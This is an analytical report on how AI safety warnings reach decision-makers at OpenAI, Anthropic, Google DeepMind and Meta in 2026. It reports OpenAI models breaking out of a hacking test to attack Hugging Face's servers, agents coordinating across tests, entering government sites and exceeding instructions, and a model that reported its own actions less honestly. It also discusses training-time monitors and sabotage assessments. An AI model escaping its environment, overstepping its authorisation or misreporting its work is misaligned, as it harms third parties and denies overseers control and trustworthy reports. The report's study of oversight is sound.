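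According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen's reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Kaplan and Mikes made much the same argument for risk managers who sit beside traders. Applied to AI, the argument is that a tester who learns of a problem halfway through training can still get the training changed. Critics quoted by TNW replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to block a product.

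Unlike an ordinary research manager, Glaese is also answerable for safety under her title. She can therefore settle conflicts between research deadlines and safety objections herself, and Altman and the board may never learn of them. The Safety Advisory Group offers a way around this, since it receives Capabilities Reports directly. But Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group in 2025, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI has not named the group's current members.

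### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for hacking. OpenAI described the changes as streamlining, while the newspaper linked them to the planned share offering. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and pointed out that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

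OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August. The company had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Both sides agree that specialists now divide the work by subject and that Scandinaro no longer leads it. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, but who manages them matters more for the reporting line. If they report mainly to managers of research or product groups, they are embedded in the groups whose models they assess. If Jain sets their pay and promotion, they belong to a safety organisation that has no separate head for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's statement supports the second possibility but leaves unclear who else directs their work. OpenAI had already described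 a similar arrangement in April 2025.

TNW also gave the case for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The disadvantage of the change is that someone else has to notice when two moderate risks combine, such as when a model that hacks well also tends to exceed its instructions. In the new structure that person is presumably Jain, who has many other duties.

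### Pauses, a release and a cancellation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI announced an unusual series of decisions about its next models, the most important of which was Astra.

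| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some research runs, and paused one type of training on coming models for two weeks | To secure and monitor its research systems better |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run, which had been on hold | New safety and security requirements were in place |
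| 1 September | Announced that it would release Astra | Safeguards were sufficient, although Astra was Critical |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models | Some AI agents had exceeded their instructions |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The pauses were costly but partial: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold, and that Astra work continued wherever it met the new rules.

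The Astra assessment was the first real test of the framework's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached its conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments. Read literally, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level, which it had not yet done. OpenAI instead wrote new requirements within weeks and paused whatever did not meet them. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised these safeguards when it needed them, although the framework had promised them in advance. The threshold still had an effect, whereas Kodak's milestones had none when its own laboratory reached one in 1986.

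OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Its evidence included two tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into hacking, while its predecessor refused 59 percent. In the other, the predecessor tried to break into forbidden systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI released the model in early September and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. It is unclear whether anyone inside the company argued for a longer delay.

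GPT-6.1 Astra was to follow in October. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that researchers voiced concerns about the model and that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports Jain as saying that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done. AP described the release as delayed, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

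This is the clearest case at OpenAI of a warning that changed a decision. People inside the company raised a specific concern, test results supported it, and the company did not release a planned product.

### Who decided

OpenAI has not publicly said who made any of these decisions. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated should have made them. Jain explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to the press, but that does not show that she had the power to order it. She may have recommended the cancellation to Glaese, or the advisory group may have recommended it to Altman. The researchers who raised concerns could have been Jain's own staff or the people who trained the model.

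The board committee's role is also mostly unknown. In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the Hugging Face incident and received regular briefings on the new security controls. But OpenAI has not said whether the committee asked for any of the pauses, approved Astra's release or discussed GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI disclosed one change in who may stop work. New monitoring software checks what advanced models do during training and testing. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof thus falls on those who want to continue, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that there was a danger. The rule seems to give safety staff real authority to pause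 work, though they share it with researchers and it covers only this kind of alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks.

### Closeness to research or outside pressure

If closeness to research made warnings effective, safety staff should have been able to find problems early and have their warnings considered before a launch. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this well. Internal tests found its faults, and OpenAI acted before any customer could encounter them. After the finding, the company also decided what to do about Astra overnight, which would be difficult if safety staff had to send reports across the company to managers who did not know the model.

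The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are the strongest evidence against this reading. Safety had been under Chen since March. According to Not For Private Gain, staff noticed in May that AI agents in separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June the people handling suspicious activity traced it to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, which OpenAI fixed before resuming such evaluations three days later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not run on these evaluations. People close to the work had signs of trouble for weeks, and the tests continued. It is unclear whether any of this reached Heidecke, Chen or the board committee, so the failure may have been more in understanding the signs than in reporting them.

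Delays had also occurred under earlier arrangements. When Kolter testified in May, his committee had already requested two delays, and safety had been part of research for at most two months. At least some warnings, or the committee's own doubts, could therefore change a release date without Glaese's new post.

Outside pressure explains the first pauses better. OpenAI says it paused research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident and stopped some training for two weeks to make its systems more secure, though it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It didn't need an internal warning to see the problem, because another company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

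A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about uncontrolled AI agents, and the office of Rep. Lieu of California publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The September pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may be a coincidence, since the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story and OpenAI then confirmed it.

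The planned share offering is harder to use as an explanation because it could have pushed OpenAI either way. A company about to sell shares wants new products and higher revenue, but it also wants to avoid another incident that frightens investors. Any decision OpenAI made could be attributed to one of these motives, so without internal records the offering helps explain the pressure on executives more than the decisions they made.

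A simpler explanation than either reading is that more capable models would probably have led to more pauses in 2026 no matter who managed the safety staff. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged Critical, so the framework had never before required it to hold back development. The threshold dated from April 2025, before safety moved under Chen and before the incident. The incident may still have made it harder for executives to interpret the rule leniently.

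The Hugging Face incident probably explains most of the July and August training pauses, while Astra's abilities and the written threshold probably explain much of the Astra delay. Internal warnings mattered most in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI gave up relatively little by cancelling it, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and customers already had a strong model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other staff warnings had no effect that summer, so the cancellation cannot show how well the reporting line usually works. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duties seriously but argues that a private company should not make such decisions alone.

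### Three dismissals

Three days after the cancellation, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

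On 8 October the dismissed researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reports by larger outlets, quotes their concern that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". The researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

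The public evidence does not show who is right. If the researchers did leak secrets, a company could reasonably dismiss them, whatever their job. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Chen's structure relies on people inside research speaking up early, and at Nokia managers learned to keep bad news to themselves after only a few visible punishments. The three researchers sent their letter to the two bodies that the framework designates to oversee risk, but publicly and after losing their jobs. It is not known whether they had approached either body before.

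### Outside assessors

OpenAI's outside evaluators had previously worked under tight restrictions. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2026). Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

On 12 September, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for secure on-site work, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

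The programme is narrower than Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that they do not have employee-level access. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, and does not mention the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers shared Mowshowitz's disappointment.

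The assessors work for other organisations, so despite their name they are not embedded in OpenAI's reporting lines. OpenAI cannot block their promotion, but it can decide how much they see and whether to invite them back. Unlike safety employees, they can also publish their findings if the publication terms allow it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. Transluce will examine how well these evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from tests of this kind, and released Astra partly because of other such results. If the tests miss important kinds of deception, even a safety team with an excellent reporting line would have passed on false reassurance.

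## Anthropic: a designated officer, a board and an outside trust

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. Its competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives one designated official a share in the decision, and a trust of outsiders elects most of the company's directors. These arrangements look stronger than OpenAI's on paper, but the same two executives approve both the assessment of a risk and the plans that depend on it. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it delayed its next big training run nine months later.

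### The officer and the chief executive

The current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, who puts the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work gets enough resources, receives reports of breaches and decides how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases.

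Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024. The policy does not name the current officer or the officer's superior. If Kaplan still holds both jobs, he presumably reports to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and he approves training runs while holding a senior role in the research they serve. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and a chief science officer would hardly meet that condition. But unlike most risk staff, Kaplan can judge a test result for himself, and he is a founder, which makes him much harder to sideline than OpenAI's short-lived heads of Preparedness were.

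Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The officer's duty to approve such decisions suggests a power to refuse, but it is unclear whether any officer has used it.

### The board and the trust

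Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes an unusual division of votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company set up by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs it.

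The Trust had only recently gained its majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the Trust, cites a 14 April 2026 announcement that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors more than half the board seats. As founders, Amodei and Kaplan share control of the special share, so the officer has a say in electing some of the directors who oversee his work.

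Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed the board's dismissal of the chief executive by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could outvote the trustees without making any such threat. He also thinks the Trust looks better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. Anthropic has announced Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a new trustee, and the choice fits that view. Bernanke knows a great deal about how institutions fail in a crisis, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a test of a model was any good.

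Anthropic does not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions. The trustees' main power is to replace directors, who can in turn replace the chief executive, but this is slow. According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), they have also had some quicker powers since April 2026. They must receive regular briefings, can demand an outside review of a risk report, and must approve the choice of reviewer. The right to demand a review is probably the most useful, because the trustees otherwise rely on briefings from the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

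### One finding on its way up

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why it continues to develop and release them. The table shows how a finding moves through the procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Advice or decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk and draft the report | Specialist staff | Advice |
| Criticise the draft | Other staff and usually outside experts | Advice |
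| Judge the assessment and settle plans for the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decision |
| Receive the report, the criticism and the decision | Board and Trust | Information about a decision already made |
| Approve the report, if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks from other companies' models | Board and Trust | Decision |
| Publish a review of the report | Outside reviewer | Advice |

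The August 2026 report had to address whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The policy sets a capability threshold for this. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Making each researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress also depends on computing power, which researchers cannot produce by working faster.

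Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the 186-page document, notes that the company kept its rating of this risk at "low" but with less confidence than before. Models scored too close to the maximum on the company's best tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

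The rating also affects who decides. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models would pose that risk anyway. A "low" rating makes that argument unnecessary, so the decision presumably stayed with Amodei and the officer. A specialist could move the decision to the directors and trustees only by persuading those two to raise the rating, which could end their sole control.

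### Reporting a breach

Staff who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously through a separate channel. They can choose among several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a summary every quarter, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. A revised procedure, released internally in February 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something would count as a breach.

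This reporting line goes to the board and includes protection against retaliation. Neither Rocha at NASA nor the middle managers at Nokia had one like it. However, it covers only breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules cannot use it, and must instead raise the concern with the people who draft and approve the risk reports.

Confirming a breach does not always lead to stricter behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, which may well be right. But the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, so the person who enforces a rule can also propose loosening it, although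 the board must agree after consulting the Trust.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

The original policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, summarises the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause development and release if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise always allowed some flexibility. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

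Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, presenting the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

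Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with careless competitors, which is when safety staff would most need a rule to cite. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves managers free to decide against it.

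Amodei defends the reasoning behind this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, because job candidates tell the employers they reject why they chose Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that races to set an example also encourages others to race, which is a bad exchange if the example is far from adequate. He adds that Amodei concedes that setting an example also works to some extent for a company in second place.

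Both arguments depend on how competitors would respond to a pause, and there is little evidence about that. The effect on warnings is clearer. Under the old policy, a tester who showed that a model needed safeguards the company lacked could cite a promise to stop. That finding is now evidence for a judgement about benefits, competitors and risk, and the two executives can accept the warning in full and still go ahead.

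### Leaving and speaking in public

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned two weeks before the new policy came out. In a letter to colleagues, which he published, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not cite a particular model or decision, or any warning that managers had rejected.

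Sharma explained his resignation publicly, as City Ethics recommends, but his letter is too general to test. It is some evidence of pressure inside the company, from someone well placed to feel it. It does not show whether his own warnings reached Amodei or Kaplan, or whether they would have changed anything. It is also weak evidence that he resigned because of the withdrawn promise, since the timing fits but the letter does not mention the promise.

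Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. If it keeps that promise, a quiet departure from Anthropic is slightly stronger evidence that the person was content than one from OpenAI was while OpenAI's exit agreements barred criticism. The person may still have been unhappy, since people have many reasons not to criticise a former employer.

Current employees have also raised their worries outside their companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They warned that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September Amodei published an essay with almost the same title that called for a slower pace. He might have written it anyway if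 he already agreed with his staff, but managers would find it hard to soften a public statement by more than a thousand people before it reached the chief executive.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between what AI could do and how well people could control it was widening dangerously fast. That they spoke to a reporter suggests that many of them did not think the internal channels were enough. But people talk to reporters for many reasons, and this does not prove that their managers had refused to listen.

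### Restricting Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it had concluded from its own tests that the model was too good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers with similar tools could exploit them. By doing this, Anthropic gave up revenue and told customers about a stronger model they could not buy.

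The thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research, but not hacking. The policy therefore did not force Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Executives chose to do so after seeing the test results. The case suggests that internal findings can change a release at Anthropic without a written rule, at least when the danger is immediate and easy to demonstrate, as when a model breaks into a computer during a test and a sceptical manager can check the result.

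The restricted launch may also have had a commercial motive. It advertised the model's capabilities, and large organisations with early access could become good customers. But a company that mainly wanted revenue could have sold the model more widely.

An older safeguard, the classifiers that automatically detect dangerous requests and answers, performed worse. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk that people with basic training could use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. A better reporting line would not have helped during those months, because nobody had a warning to send. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for voluntarily disclosing such problems, provided that it has not left out the worst ones.

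### What METR found that the risk report had missed

METR, which also assesses OpenAI's models, began reviewing Anthropic's own arguments about risk in 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined Anthropic's claim that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. Anthropic sent METR a revised text before the review was published, so the exchange had some effect on what the company wrote.

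The February risk report had argued that there was a low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised two objections. The first, citing METR's earlier research, was how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of the kind Anthropic had used. The second was that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before it could do all of it. The review did not apply to Mythos Preview, a stronger model that already worried Anthropic most.

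Anthropic was still adjusting its definition of the threshold in July. Under the revised wording, models do not cross the threshold if progress stays steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the August report, it judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many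 outsiders then revised their forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive.

Five days later Anthropic declared in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Securities law may have added to the pressure, since a company can be liable for misleading investors in such a document. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amendment a week earlier had already added text on AI safety. The company may therefore have been reconsidering its position before METR published, perhaps because it had seen METR's draft.

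Anthropic's specialists had more data than METR and knew the models better, so a lack of information does not easily explain the difference. Part of it may come from what each side measured. In its August statement, Anthropic compared its research with that of an imagined version of the company without AI, which depends heavily on what staff believe about their own productivity. METR compared the models' improvement with that of an earlier period, which is closer to the policy's test and leaves less room for wishful thinking. People who have spent months making a definition workable are also likely to apply it carefully, but less likely than an outsider to ask whether it measures the right thing.

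Motives may matter too. Reporting that the threshold had been crossed would have created work and embarrassment for the specialists' colleagues and superiors, whereas METR's reputation depends on finding such problems. But METR's review shows only that the report Amodei and the officer approved was too optimistic. Someone inside may have made the same objection in comments on the draft, but Anthropic does not publish those comments. In July the company had also reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The change was meant to protect sensitive information, but it also left fewer people who could notice an omission.

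Outside review also has weaknesses. METR saw only what Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement of evidence it cannot see. METR also cannot stop a training run. The outside check became stronger once a model crossed the threshold, because Anthropic must now obtain a full external review whenever a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information.

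### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it postponed the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft and to make the model behave more reliably as intended.

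Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's first pauses that summer had followed an attack by its own models. He was prepared to extend the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had also paused launches of new frontier models. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

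Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the pause will hardly slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because only the training run stops, while researchers keep improving the methods that the later run will use.

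| Measure | Estimated postponement | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as a law | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
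| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as a law | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

The estimates for the waits assume that Anthropic or the industry would apply a wait to every new model throughout a period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently confirm the group's estimates. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days very inadequate and compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff.

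These figures measure how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, but postponing them was not the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives only days later than it otherwise would have. If it does not, it will have lost some of its lead and achieved very little. Neither the modelling nor the length of the delay shows which will happen.

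It is unclear whose warning, if anyone's, led to the decision. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, which could mean that he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided jointly. METR published its findings in the month the training run should have begun, and Anthropic's staff had been expressing alarm since at least then. Amodei was also campaigning for a law to slow the industry, shortly before a new Congress took office, and slowing down first would make his case more persuasive. In October Mowshowitz had read the share-offering document to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The company then delayed its training run alone, nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so.

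## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what is disclosed and what the law requires

Anthropic's policy specifies which two officials decide whether a model goes ahead, and Meta's published rules are about as specific. Google DeepMind describes the decision in detail but not the people who make it. Very little is known about xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Laws in the European Union, California and New York have begun to require more disclosure, but they mostly let companies choose their own reporting lines.

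### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind develops Google's Gemini models. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets capability thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Staff test a new model before its first release outside the company. They also set lower "alert thresholds", meant to show when a model might cross the real threshold before the next full test.

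If a model does cross one, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the argument. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance does not identify that function. Other Google documents describe four bodies that could be involved.

| Body | Known members | Role |
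|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Reviews projects and advises the teams behind them |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Works with the first council on extreme risks |
| Launch Review forum | Unclear | Approves the release of models |
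| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities |

The first two rows come from Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated web page, and the others from Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). The Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model, so it is probably the "governance function" in the framework. It is not publicly known who sits on the forum, whether safety staff have a vote, or how often it has refused or delayed a model.

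Both co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council work for the laboratory whose projects they review. As chief operating officer, Ibrahim presumably reports to the laboratory's chief executive, who reports to the chief executive of Google. A warning about a model would therefore normally reach Google's top managers through the head of the laboratory that built it. The AGI Futures Council brings Alphabet's directors closer to the subject than most boards are, but it deals with long-term questions. It is unclear whether a tester who had been overruled on an upcoming release could raise the concern with that council.

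In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

The framework also limits what a warning can stop. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further training, although it does require adequate protection against theft of the model. A tester who found alarming hacking ability halfway through training could therefore use the framework to demand better security and delay a launch, but not to halt training. By contrast, OpenAI's rules for its highest threshold led it to pause some development of Astra.

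When judging the remaining risk, Google DeepMind may also consider what competitors have released. If a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards is already available, releasing another adds less danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful developer lowers the standard for all of them. A tester's warning can also have less influence because of another company's release.

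An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else. This seems fair. Google DeepMind has thought carefully about what to measure, but an outsider can follow the procedure only up to the point where somebody has to say no.

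### Meta's automated reviews and its chief AI officer

In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and other risks in products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions that the team would then confirm it had met. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new and complicated ones, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because it needed fewer people for automated reviews.

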